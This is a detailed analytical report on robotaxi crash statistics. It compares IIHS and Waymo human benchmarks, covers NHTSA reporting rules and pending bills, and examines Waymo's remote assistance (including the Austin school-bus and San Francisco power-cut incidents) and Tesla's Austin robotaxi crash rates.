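Waymo would have needed about 203 police-reportable crashes to match the human rate. To reach that number, the researchers would have to have wrongly rejected 139 crashes, or 45% of those they excluded. That seems unlikely, because many of the rejected crashes were bumps and scrapes at very low speed.

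Some federal reports mention police involvement, which offers a rough check on the coding. The police were involved in 68% of the crashes that the researchers judged reportable, 42% of the borderline ones and 16% of those they rejected. Teoh and colleagues take this as a sign that, if anything, they counted too many crashes. But 16% of the rejected crashes is about 92, which brings the total with police involvement to about 180, slightly more than the 159 they kept. If Waymo's driverless count were too low in the same proportion, its rate would be 1.45 and its advantage 64%. The coding therefore looks reasonable, but it does not clearly overcount crashes.

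The filter may exclude slightly too many injury crashes. Across all companies, the researchers rejected 34 of the 75 crashes with a known injury, or 45%, mostly minor ones. Waymo's driverless cars had 14 police-reportable injury crashes, or 0.28 per million miles, which is 81% below the human rate of 1.49. If the researchers had rejected only 32% of injury crashes, the share NHTSA estimates go unreported, Waymo's advantage would have been about 77%. In another seven Waymo crashes, it was unknown whether anyone was hurt, and counting all seven as injury crashes would lower the 81% to 72%.

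Empty cars also affect the injury comparison, because they have no one inside to be hurt. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it, but 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved a car with nobody on board, such as one on its way to pick up a passenger. Of those 31 crashes, 25 (81%) caused only property damage, compared with 18 (55%) of the 33 crashes with people on board.

If Waymo's empty cars had carried people, and their crashes had caused injuries as often as those of its occupied cars, Waymo would have had about eight more crashes with an actual or possible injury. Its advantage on that measure would fall from 75% to 66%. This rough estimate assumes that empty and occupied cars have equally severe crashes, which nobody has shown.

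Whether to adjust for empty cars depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how many people Waymo's cars injure per mile should include the empty cars, because the lower number of injuries is real. A passenger deciding whether to ride should discount that lower number, since the passenger's car will not be empty. Teoh and colleagues point out that the benefit to a city could disappear if robotaxis add many empty miles to its traffic. Empty cars may also lower the main crash rate slightly, because a crash in which no passenger can be hurt is less likely to seem worth reporting.

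Differences in roads and record-keeping are harder to adjust for. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and the human drivers' miles include fast suburban roads that Waymo did not use. Arizona also requires police reports at $300 of damage, so the human crash rate for Phoenix includes crashes too minor to appear in California's figures. This may make Waymo look safer by comparison in Phoenix, where it drove most. However, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers, which could mean that Waymo did more of its driving at night. The researchers could not calculate separate rates by speed limit or time of day because the mileage data do not include either.

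### Two human rates for San Francisco

IIHS's 81% reduction in injury crashes is almost the same as the 82% that Waymo reports for a longer period. But IIHS's injury crash rates for both Waymo and human drivers are less than half the rates Waymo reports, and the reductions are similar only because both rates are lower by about the same proportion. The human rates differ much more in San Francisco, where IIHS gives 1.27 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's benchmark is 6.71, more than five times as high.

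Part of the gap comes from two adjustments that Waymo makes and IIHS does not. Removing them one at a time shows how much of the gap remains.

| Human injury-crash rate for San Francisco | Per million miles |
|---|---|
| Waymo's benchmark | 6.71 |
| Without the correction for unreported crashes (multiply by 0.68) | 4.56 |
| Also without the weighting toward streets where Waymo drives (divide by about 1.3) | 3.5 |
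| IIHS's rate | 1.27 |

Waymo corrects its human crash rate for unreported crashes, while IIHS corrects for them by removing minor robotaxi crashes. This is why IIHS counts 0.31 Waymo injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and Waymo counts 0.67. Because both make a correction, Waymo's does not make its method more favourable overall. Comparing Waymo's human rate with IIHS's robotaxi rate would correct for unreported crashes twice.

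The two adjustments leave an almost threefold gap, probably mostly because they cover different areas. Waymo used San Francisco County, where its cars mainly drove during the study. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places with less crowded streets. Missing crashes may also explain some of the gap. California's records often lack coordinates, so the researchers matched crashes to the urban area by place name. Any crashes they missed would lower the rate, because the mileage came from a separate federal table. The years and vehicle types also differ. Nobody has published a breakdown, so how much each cause contributes is uncertain.

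Waymo's area better matches where its cars drove. Teoh and colleagues argue that the wider area is reasonable because people drive throughout it. The wider area is also more practical because researchers can take the mileage straight from federal tables without further assumptions.

In the comparison least favourable to Waymo, its own figure of 0.67, which includes every alleged injury, is still 47% below IIHS's human rate of 1.27. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be between 32% and 60%. Using IIHS's rates for both Waymo and human drivers gives a reduction of about 75%, but this rests on only five Waymo crashes, and the interval runs from 43% to 92%. Waymo's benchmark gives a reduction of 90%. All three comparisons support the claim that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes in San Francisco than human drivers, but the 90% figure needs an explanation of which human drivers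 it refers to.

### What the reports can't show about human help

Each federal report has a field for the type of driver or operator, but Waymo and Cruise filled it in differently. In the IIHS data, companies entered "none" for 372 crashes, all of them Waymo's, and a remote operator for 112, all of them Cruise's. The two companies ran similar kinds of service, and Waymo also uses remote assistants, so the field does not separate crashes that involved remote staff from those that did not.

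Of the crashes listed with a remote operator, 37% were police-reportable, compared with 17% of those listed with none. The difference reflects only that Cruise's reported crashes were more often serious than Waymo's, and is not evidence that remote help makes crashes worse.

The field also combines remote driving with remote assistance, so a reader cannot tell whether a person was steering the car or was available to give it guidance. Separating the two would help, but the field would still record only what kind of staff the company had. To learn whether a person contributed to a crash, a researcher would need to know whether a remote session was open at the time and what the person told the car to do.

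The data contain weak evidence that safety drivers prevent some crashes. Among the police-reportable crashes, the automated car struck something in 17 of the 105 with no driver on board (16%) and in 4 of the 53 with a driver on board (8%). The automated car was or may have been the main contributor in 19 of the 105 crashes without a driver and 4 of the 53 with one. Safety drivers who brake before the software hits something would produce this difference. But the counts are small enough that it could be due to chance, and the supervised crashes come from a different mix of companies and places.

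A direct test would compare one company's crash rate with and without safety drivers, on the same streets and with the same software. Waymo had 25 police-reportable crashes under supervision during the study, but the researchers had no matching supervised mileage, so they could not calculate how much the rate differed with a safety driver.

### Which fixes NHTSA and Congress have taken up

NHTSA expects about 5,425 crash reports a year on automated driving systems. Reading them all would be about 19 times the yearly workload of Teoh and colleagues, who had 977 incidents to read from three and a half years. They call their method unsustainable and want data that researchers can download and use directly. IIHS (2026) sent NHTSA a list of proposed changes in April, before the study came out. In May, NHTSA answered these and other comments in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026)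 and left the order unchanged.

| Proposed change | NHTSA's position |
|---|---|
| Monthly mileage by location, with supervised and driverless miles separate | Declined, because it would change the order's purpose and add to companies' work |
| The level of automation in use just before impact | Not adopted; the 30-second rule stays for now |
| Separate entries for remote driving and remote assistance | Not adopted |
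| One up-to-date record per crash | Partly done in 2025, when NHTSA stopped requiring two companies to report the same crash |
| Fewer redactions, and none of entire descriptions | No new limit; NHTSA will keep reviewing confidentiality claims |
| Standard codes for injuries, damage and crash type | Not adopted |

The standard injury code would be KABCO, the scale American police use, which runs from killed to no apparent injury. Researchers would then no longer have to guess whether police would call a company's "moderate" injury serious.

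NHTSA's main argument is that the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons between companies. The agency can ask for mileage during an investigation. Its account of the order's purpose is fair, but mileage would also help find defects. Ten similar crashes are much more worrying in 100,000 miles than in 10 million, and NHTSA would have to open an investigation to learn the mileage. The agency has asked for such figures before, in its settlement with Cruise.

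For similar reasons, the agency declined to require reports of near misses and of successful interventions by the automation. It plans to make the order a permanent regulation, which would let the public ask for changes again, and has promised to reconsider the 30-second rule then. The current order expires in April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued it.

Two bills in Congress would require companies to report their mileage. Representative Kevin Mullin introduced the AV Safety Data Act in July 2025, and Senator Markey introduced a Senate version in January 2026, according to Senator Markey's office (2026). The text before the U.S. Congress would require monthly mileage reports broken down by model, major software version, county, type of road, and whether the car had an occupant. It would also make the order's crash reporting a regulation. The *AV Safety Data Act One Pager* from Senator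 Markey's office adds sudden braking to the data companies would report.

The bill would fix several problems in the IIHS study by letting researchers calculate crash rates for every company, compare software versions and see how many miles the cars drove empty. But an occupant could be a passenger or a safety driver, so the occupancy data alone would not separate supervised miles from driverless ones.

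The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* is a broader bill that would set national rules for automated cars. According to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, it would replace the Standing General Order with a national repository of serious crashes and require companies to report their total automated miles every quarter for at least five years. States could use the repository but could not demand crash reports that it already covers. The quarterly totals would provide an overall crash rate for each company, but they would be much less useful than Waymo's current figures if companies did not also have to break them down by city and type of supervision.

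Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, objected that a draft of the bill covered only Level 3 and above, leaving out the Level 2 systems that now account for thousands of federal reports a year. Briceno (2026) reported in *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* that the bill advanced by a vote of 12 to 11 during the House Energy and Commerce Committee's deliberations in February.

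Waymo supports the call for stronger reporting requirements, and the industry's trade association has proposed a national data repository. But Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* described legislation in Congress as stalled after the IIHS study came out. In May, a House committee approved incident reporting for automated trucks as part of a large transportation bill, but Covington notes that the bill does not direct NHTSA to set up a similar framework for other automated vehicles. Transportation legislation was still contested in mid-November, when *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) covered a campaign against it.

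NHTSA may act sooner on remote assistance. In March 2026 its staff said they would seek comments in the coming months on updated guidance for companies that use it. Guidance could encourage companies to describe how their remote staff work, but would not require them to report how often those staff intervene.

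## Waymo's remote assistants

Federal crash reports contain almost no information about how remote assistants affect Waymo's crash rate. Waymo's own documents and its answers to a US senator explain how the assistants work, but the company does not disclose how often its cars need them.

### How a request works

Waymo's explainer *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car approaching a construction site with cones in an unusual arrangement. The car sends an assistant a question about which lane the cones close. The assistant sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video. The software then combines the assistant's answer with what the sensors show.

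Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, gave more detail in a February 2026 letter to Senator Markey. The simplest requests are to check whether a car is empty or clean. In harder cases, the assistant can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path around an obstacle. The senator's office published the letter with other companies' replies, including *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from a driverless truck company.

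The software sends a request when a situation is ambiguous, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. It keeps working on the problem while it waits and, according to McNamara, resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. Many requests therefore involve no human contribution.

The software can also reject a suggestion or delay following it. In one Waymo video, the car waits to take a proposed path because a cyclist is about to enter it, then moves once the path is clear. If the software determines that stopping is safest, the car may stop despite the assistant's advice, and sometimes a roadside crew has to retrieve it.

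Waymo says its assistants answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average, including the network delay in both directions. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. The network round trip therefore takes about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, and the rest is mostly the time a person needs to look at the scene and respond.

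A separate group of senior assistants, all in the United States, handles collisions, police and towing. Waymo has also built a tool that lets them prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 they had used it only in training. During the response to a shooting in Austin, a police officer got into a Waymo car and drove it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

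### Which errors an assistant can prevent

At 25 mph, a car travels about 180 feet in five seconds. If a cyclist swerves in front of it, the car will have hit or missed the cyclist before an assistant can answer. McNamara wrote that Waymo leaves real-time collision avoidance to the software and does not design the requests for that purpose.

Assistants can help when the car can wait. They might work out whether a road is closed, what a worker's hand signal means or whether it is safe to pass a stalled truck. A wrong decision could send the car into a trench or oncoming traffic, but the car can stand still or move slowly while an assistant looks at the scene.

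The masking formula can reflect this if *e*, the rate of software errors that would end in a crash without human help, is split in two. Let *eₐ* be the rate of such errors in situations where the software asks for help in time, and *eₙ* the rate of all the others. Then

observed rate = *eₐ*(1 − *c*) + *eₙ* + *h* + *b*

A safety driver can reduce both kinds of error, but a remote assistant can reduce only *eₐ*. Suppose the software alone would make 3 errors per million miles that end in a crash, and would ask for help in time for 0.5 of those 3. Even perfect assistants could lower the crash rate only to 2.5 per million miles, and removing them would raise it by at most 0.5.

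As with Cruise, most requests probably don't belong in *eₐ*, because without an answer the car would have stayed where it was.

### What Waymo told the Senate

On February 3, 2026, Senator Markey sent seven companies 14 questions about their remote staff. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, revealed that some of its assistants work overseas. According to Futurism, he declined to say how many assistants there were or exactly where they worked. Waymo released more information two weeks later.

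| Question | Waymo's answer |
|---|---|
| Assistants on duty | About 70 worldwide at any time |
| Locations | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, with about half the assistants in each country |
| Cars per assistant | Withheld, though 70 assistants for 3,000 cars is an average of 43 |
| Time to answer a request | Seconds on average, with no worst case given |
| Frequency of requests | Withheld |
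| Share of requests in which a person changed the car's plan | Withheld |
| Crashes and near misses to which remote help contributed | Withheld |
| Internal rules for remote assistance | Withheld |

McNamara argued that the missing figures would give competitors insight into Waymo's engineering progress and expansion plans. He also wrote that the raw number of requests is not material to understanding how the software performs, because the software resolves most of them itself. A raw count could mislead people, but Waymo could avoid that by reporting the requests a person answered separately from those the software resolved.

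Other companies' replies show that some of this information can be made public. Motional, another robotaxi developer, told the senator that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. It also said that remote assistance had not contributed to any crash or near miss. May Mobility withheld its request rate partly because companies don't measure it the same way, a problem that a common definition would solve.

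Waymo's staffing figures put a rough upper limit on how often people can help. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock provides 11,760 hours of work a week. The fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour of an assistant's work. If an answer took 30 seconds on average, an assistant working without a pause could give 120 an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles of driving.

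The real frequency is probably much lower, because Waymo needs spare capacity for busy periods and some of the 70 assistants handle collisions and towing. But Waymo's staffing does not rule out help as frequent as Cruise reported, which was one session every four to five miles.

Waymo also cites an outside audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD and has published a summary of the results (Waymo, 2025). The auditors spent several days at a remote assistance centre, examined training and daily operations, and checked that the staff were assisting the cars and not driving them. The audit is good evidence that Waymo follows industry practice, but it isn't good evidence of how the assistants affect the crash rate.

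Markey's report emphasised where the assistants work and what licences they hold. Waymo's assistants in the Philippines need a local driver's licence, not an American one, although Waymo trains them in US road rules. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced in March that he had asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote operations and was preparing a bill. The bill would set standards for location, network delay and qualifications, and require companies to report on these operations. The reporting requirement matters most for judging a crash rate. The distance to the Philippines adds only about 0.2 seconds to an exchange that takes several seconds.

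### The school buses in Austin

In January 2026, as described earlier, an assistant wrongly told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus did not have active signals. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, this happened at about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, in clear daylight, while the bus's red lights were flashing. The empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop.

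Three other vehicles then passed the bus, and a fourth passed before the assistant answered. When the Waymo car moved off, the vehicle behind followed it past the bus. Six vehicles passed the bus, one of them Waymo's.

The car had been right to stop, but the remote assistant's answer led it to drive on. In his report, Markey asked whether the assistant had a US driver's licence and whether network delay had made the picture out of date. Neither is a likely explanation, because the assistant was in Novi, Michigan, and the bus was standing still, so a picture half a second old would have looked much the same. The NTSB's account does not explain the mistake, and the board had not yet determined a probable cause.

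All seven companies told Markey that their software would not follow dangerous advice, but his report cites this incident as a reason to doubt that. The safeguard probably works better when the car's sensors can check the advice. For example, they can detect a cyclist in a path that an assistant proposes. In Austin, the software requested help because it was uncertain what the bus's signals meant, so it had little basis for overruling the assistant's answer.

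Waymo had already recalled its software over school buses, but for a different reason. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, traces the problem to an August 20, 2025 release that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. When a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was in the bus's way and moved it off while the stop arm was still out.

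Waymo first recorded this problem on September 22, when one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17. It filed the recall on December 10, reporting 12 citations and no collisions. The remote assistant's wrong answer came almost two months after the update.

Waymo's cars continued to have problems around school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Atlanta's schools recorded six more. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB is investigating another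 Austin incident, on March 25.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the update had worked. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging but does not settle whether the update worked, because schools were closed for part of that time and not every violation leads to a citation.

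NHTSA has not established what caused the later incidents, and opening a query does not mean it has found a defect. If assistants gave wrong answers in many of them, Waymo may need to change the assistants' training or the questions its cars send. If the cars moved off without an answer, the problem is still in the software. Waymo could tell these cases apart because it logs every interaction between a car and an assistant.

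None of the 12 cited violations or the January 12 incident changed Waymo's crash rate, because no one was hit. In the formula, a wrong answer adds to *h* only when a crash follows. Any of these incidents could have become a serious crash if a child had stepped out, so counting illegal passes reveals the danger much sooner than counting crashes.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco darkened traffic signals on major roads. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes requests confirmation from an assistant that it is safe to go. Waymo (2025) reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

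At least three Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's (SFCTA) account of a later city hearing. Waymo apologised for the disruption and acknowledged that the surge had also slowed answers on its hotline for emergency crews.

Even if all 7,000 crossings that day had needed a 30-second answer, the requests would have taken about 58 hours of work, a small fraction of the 1,680 hours that 70 assistants on duty all day provide. Waymo did not disclose how many assistants were working on December 20, but the day's total alone is unlikely to have caused the backlog. The requests may have come too close together or taken much longer than usual, or too few assistants may have had the certification Waymo requires for each type of request.

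A queue can form quickly even when there are normally enough staff. Suppose 70 assistants can each answer two requests a minute, for a total of 140. If requests normally arrive at 70 a minute, half the staff's time is free, and cars get an answer within seconds. If requests triple to 210 a minute, the backlog grows by 70 a minute. After ten minutes, 700 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another five minutes.

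Cars that stop because no assistant has answered them can also block each other. Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies technology, published a commentary noting that some robotaxis had trapped others. Staff might need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if each assistant handles one car's request at a time.

Phil Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the disruption an "operational management failure". Missy Cummings, who has studied robotaxi crashes, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to set rules for how companies use remote assistance. One such rule could limit how many cars may operate when assistants are overloaded. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available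 if necessary.

The power cut is the closest thing to a public test of what happens when remote help runs short. The failures Waymo acknowledged were delays, not collisions, which supports its claim that a car can remain safe without an answer from a remote assistant. Blocking an ambulance can still lead to a death, but a crash rate would not include it.

Such an emergency would also have very little effect on the crash rate. At 4 million miles a week, one day's driving in all of Waymo's cities is about 0.2% of its 271.3 million driverless miles. If cars crashed ten times as often as usual on such a day, the overall rate would rise by only about 2%. Waymo's rate therefore describes how its cars perform when assistants answer within seconds, as they normally do. The cars could perform much worse when answers take longer without changing the rate much.

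### Is the crash rate complete?

One view is that remote assistance is part of the service. Changing Lanes, a newsletter, compares Waymo's assistants to air traffic controllers and notes that the company has described their work publicly since 2024. If Waymo plans to keep employing assistants, a crash rate without them would apply to a service that nobody offers.

This is a good argument for a passenger choosing a ride. The comparison with air traffic control is less exact because controllers watch the aircraft in their area, while Waymo's assistants wait for requests.

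Critics reply that the rate depends on staffing the public cannot see. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that providing even one input can make an assistant a driver. He suggests that a Waymo car could count as Level 2 for the few tens of seconds while it gets help. The label does not fit well because a Level 2 driver has to watch the road and be ready to brake at any moment, although the assistant in Austin did make a driving decision.

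Claims Journal links to reports that Waymo plans a fleet of 20,000 cars. At the February ratio of about 43 cars per assistant, that fleet would need about 467 assistants on duty. If only 140 were on duty, each would serve about 143 cars.

Fewer assistants per car would not necessarily be a problem. McNamara wrote that requests per mile have fallen materially and that Waymo will adjust its staffing as they continue to fall. If each car needed help 15% as often, 70 assistants could serve 20,000 cars about as well as they served 3,000. The public cannot check whether requests are falling that fast.

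If Waymo cut too many remote assistants, the first signs would probably be longer waits and more blocked streets, as in the power cut. Crashes could also increase if hurried assistants gave more wrong answers. Waymo measures its assistants' correctness and handling time, so it should be able to tell whether they make more mistakes when busy, but it doesn't publish either measure.

To settle the dispute, Waymo would first need to publish the number of requests per thousand miles, broken down by type and by whether a person answered before the software resolved them. These figures would show how the workload changes as the fleet grows, but not how many crashes the assistants prevent. Waymo's cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than its human benchmark. If assistants answered one request every five miles, they would account for that whole difference if one answer in about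 65,000 prevented an injury crash. If they answered one every 100 miles, one answer in about 3,200 would have to prevent an injury crash.

Waymo would therefore also need to find out how often the software would have done something unsafe without an assistant's answer. It could simulate what the software would have done each time an assistant changed the car's plan, as in the test suggested earlier for Cruise. The simulations would have to run longer than the few seconds Waymo used for its Phoenix takeovers, because a car might wait before making a mistake.

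The third requirement is a record of what happened after each answer, including near misses and traffic violations, so that incidents like the one in Austin count even when nobody is hurt.

Waymo could get a useful result from about nine days of driving, the time its fleet takes to cover 5 million miles at its February pace. Suppose it simulated the default for every changed plan over those miles and found no injury crashes. If the simulations were accurate, the rule of three would put the number of injury crashes that assistants prevent below 0.6 per million miles, at 95% confidence, however often the cars asked for help. That is less than a fifth of the difference between Waymo's injury crash rate and the higher rate for human drivers.

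## Tesla's Austin robotaxis with safety monitors on board

Tesla put an employee in every car when it opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, whereas Waymo's remote assistants help a car only when it sends a request. By February 2026, news outlets were reporting that Tesla's robotaxis crashed four times as often as human drivers with an employee on board. That comparison uses real crash reports, but it relies on estimated mileage and a human benchmark that counts a different kind of event.

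### The cars and their monitors

Tesla started with about a dozen Model Ys, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic* (2025). By February 2026 it had 43 cars in Austin, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's Texas Robotaxis Crash 4 Times More Often Than A Human Driver*. Tesla also carried paying passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the two fleets totaled "well over 500" cars, MarketBeat reported, so most of the cars were in California.

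Tesla's Bay Area cars have a safety driver, but in Austin the company moved that person to the front passenger seat. ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble* explains that this move put the software in a higher level of automation, so Tesla had to start reporting the service's crashes under the Standing General Order.

The Austin monitors had a kill switch but could not steer, so they had to ask for remote help if a car got stuck. Tesla began removing monitors from some customer rides in January 2026, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q4 Earnings* (2026). All 17 crashes that Tesla reported from July 2025 through March 2026 happened with a monitor on board.

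### Where "four times worse" came from

In February 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) counted 14 crashes in Tesla's reports to NHTSA. Electrek, a news site about electric cars, started from the roughly 700,000 paid miles through November in Tesla's earnings report and assumed that the fleet had reached 800,000 by mid-January (quoted on the blog DSHR, 2026). Fourteen crashes in 800,000 miles is one every 57,000 miles, or 17.5 per million.

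For human drivers, Electrek used Tesla's own estimate of one minor collision every 229,000 miles, or about 4.4 per million. The robotaxi rate is four times as high. Based on 14 crashes, the 95% interval for the robotaxi rate is about 10 to 29 per million miles, or 2.2 to 6.7 times the human figure. If the inputs were right, chance could not explain the difference.

The figure reached a wide audience through two Fortune articles, *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) and *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026). Gioino also compared the 14 crashes with a federal estimate of one crash every 500,000 miles, which makes the robotaxis look eight times as bad as human drivers. That comparison is weaker because the federal figure leaves out crashes not reported to the police and, at about 2 per million miles, appears to count crashes instead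 of crashed vehicles.

### How far the cars had driven

Tesla has not published monthly mileage for Austin. It publishes a chart of cumulative paid robotaxi miles, but the version in its *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) has no breakdown by city. People have read different totals from the chart. In January, Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* put the total through November at about 500,000 miles, not 700,000. Tesla North reported that the total had passed 600,000 by late January. At 600,000 miles, the rate would be 23 crashes per million miles.

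Some of those miles may also come from California. According to a summary by VectorShift, Tesla told investors on an October 2025 call that its Austin cars had driven more than 250,000 miles with nobody in the driver's seat, and that its Bay Area cars had driven more than 1 million miles. The chart's total was still well below 1.25 million miles at the end of the year, so it cannot include all the Bay Area driving, but it could include some.

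The jump from 250,000 miles in late October to 700,000 by the end of November is suspicious, because even a fleet of 43 cars would have had to average about 270 miles per car per day. Electrek's estimate implies that the same number of cars then averaged about 50 miles a day until mid-January. If the Austin cars had driven less than 800,000 miles, their crash rate was higher than the published one.

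But "paid" miles probably leave out a lot of driving. A Reuters story carried by The Standard, *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*, described a later total from Tesla as the distance paying customers had travelled. The cars also drive without customers, for example on the way to a pickup, and crashes on those trips still count. Of the 14 crashes, seven happened with no passenger in the car and five with at least one. The published accounts of the other two are unclear about whether a passenger was in the car.

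If the cars drove one unpaid mile for every paid mile, 800,000 paid miles would mean 1.6 million miles in total, and the crash rate would be half the published one. Dividing only the crashes with passengers aboard by the paid miles gives a similar rate of 6 to 9 crashes per million miles.

The crash count changes too, because reports arrive late. ArenaEV counted four crashes in the first 250,000 miles. Later reports raised the number through September to seven, which makes the early rate at least 75% higher than it first appeared. In January, Electrek saw signs of improvement because October and November had only one crash each. Tesla then reported five more crashes for December and January.

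The rate may have fallen after that. Tesla had reported 17 crashes through March 2026, only three more than in the February count. BASENOR's *Tesla Robotaxi Miles*, a post on a vendor's blog, puts the chart's total at about 1.7 million paid miles by then, although its figures for the following quarter imply 1.5 million. The cumulative rate is therefore 10 or 11 crashes per million miles. Tesla's software may have improved, but the chart's total also includes rides without monitors, and some crashes from those months may not have been reported yet.

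### What Tesla withheld until May 2026

During this debate, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA could read the written descriptions of the crashes. The public reports gave details such as the car's speed, the object struck and any injury, but they replaced each description with a notice that it might contain confidential business information.

Other companies had also blacked out entire crash descriptions in reports from before 2025. But by the time Tesla's service began, Tesla was the only operator of automated driving systems that withheld every description, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Competitors including Waymo and Zoox were publishing theirs. Tesla argued that publication would harm it financially because competitors could use the descriptions to assess its progress.

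In May 2026, Tesla filed new versions of all its older reports without the confidentiality claim. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces the accounts and sorts them by who or what caused the contact. The table divides them a little further.

| What happened | First 14 crashes | All 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else hit the stopped Tesla | 4 | 6 |
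| Another vehicle hit the Tesla while it was moving at 2 or 6 mph | 2 | 2 |
| The software touched a fixed or parked object | 6 | 6 |
| A dog ran into the Tesla's path | 1 | 1 |
| A remote operator drove into something | 1 | 2 |

Several crashes were quite different from what the bare data had suggested. A pedicab clipped the mirror of a Tesla waiting at a red light, though Electrek had written in January that the robotaxi "hit a cyclist". In a September crash that Electrek had listed as a collision while backing, the other car was reversing, not the Tesla. Gioino had singled out a 17 mph crash into a fixed object as perhaps the most damning. According to Tesla, uneven pavement had punctured a tyre, and the flat tyre touched a curb as the car pulled over.

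Electrek read the crash descriptions and concluded that the software was not at fault in most of the 17 crashes. The count is 11 if it includes the crash involving a dog and the two that happened while someone was driving the Tesla remotely. In the remaining eight of those 11, slightly less than half of all the crashes, another road user hit the Tesla. Electrek also asked whether the software's caution contributes to some of these eight. In one, the Tesla had stopped in a right-turn lane to yield and was creeping forward at up to 2 mph, still yielding, when an SUV hit it from behind.

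In five of the six contacts with fixed or parked objects, the software seems to have miscalculated the clearance. The cars drove into a metal chain at a parking lot entrance, clipped a trailer hitch that stuck out into a street, scraped a mirror on a parked tow truck, backed into a wooden pole and touched a curb while parking. Only the car that hit the trailer hitch was going faster than 6 mph. The sixth contact was the one with the flat tyre.

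The Teslas' average speed across all 17 crashes was 5.9 mph. That average includes six cars that were standing still and does not reflect the other vehicle's speed, so it is less reassuring than it sounds. Two crashes caused minor injuries. The monitor in the car hit by the SUV later reported pain and sought a medical evaluation.

The descriptions still come from Tesla, which has revised some of the details. It first reported the SUV crash as property damage only and later added the hospital visit. In two other cases it first reported that airbags had gone off and that the car needed a tow, then withdrew that report. Video of the crashes would let outsiders check the descriptions, and even without video the police or the other drivers could confirm some of them.

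### A human benchmark that counts harder impacts

The robotaxi crash count in the ratio has to include crashes that other people caused, because Tesla's human benchmark includes crashes regardless of fault.

The more serious problem is that the federal order covers much slighter contacts than Tesla's example of a low-severity collision. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety file prepared for European regulators, gives the example of an event in which the restraint system, which controls the airbags and similar devices, came close to deploying. The 14 robotaxi crashes reported under the order include a pedicab brushing a mirror and a tyre touching a curb at 2 mph, and neither would be likely to come close to setting off an airbag.

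Nobody counted the human minor collisions directly either. Tesla explains that it began with a federal sample of police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow. Dividing the miles Americans drive by the number of vehicles in such crashes gave the national rate of major collisions. It then took the ratio of minor to major collisions among people driving Teslas and applied it to the whole country:

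US minor-collision rate = US major-collision rate × (Tesla minor collisions ÷ Tesla major collisions)

TeslaMagz gives the resulting major-collision rate as one every 699,000 miles, or 1.43 per million. A rate of 4.4 minor collisions per million therefore implies about three minor collisions for each major one. If that ratio is different for drivers of older cars than for Tesla drivers, the benchmark is wrong. TeslaMagz also gives a lower figure of 178,000 miles between minor collisions, apparently for non-highway roads. That figure better matches Austin's streets, and with it the robotaxis' crash rate would be about three times the human benchmark instead of four.

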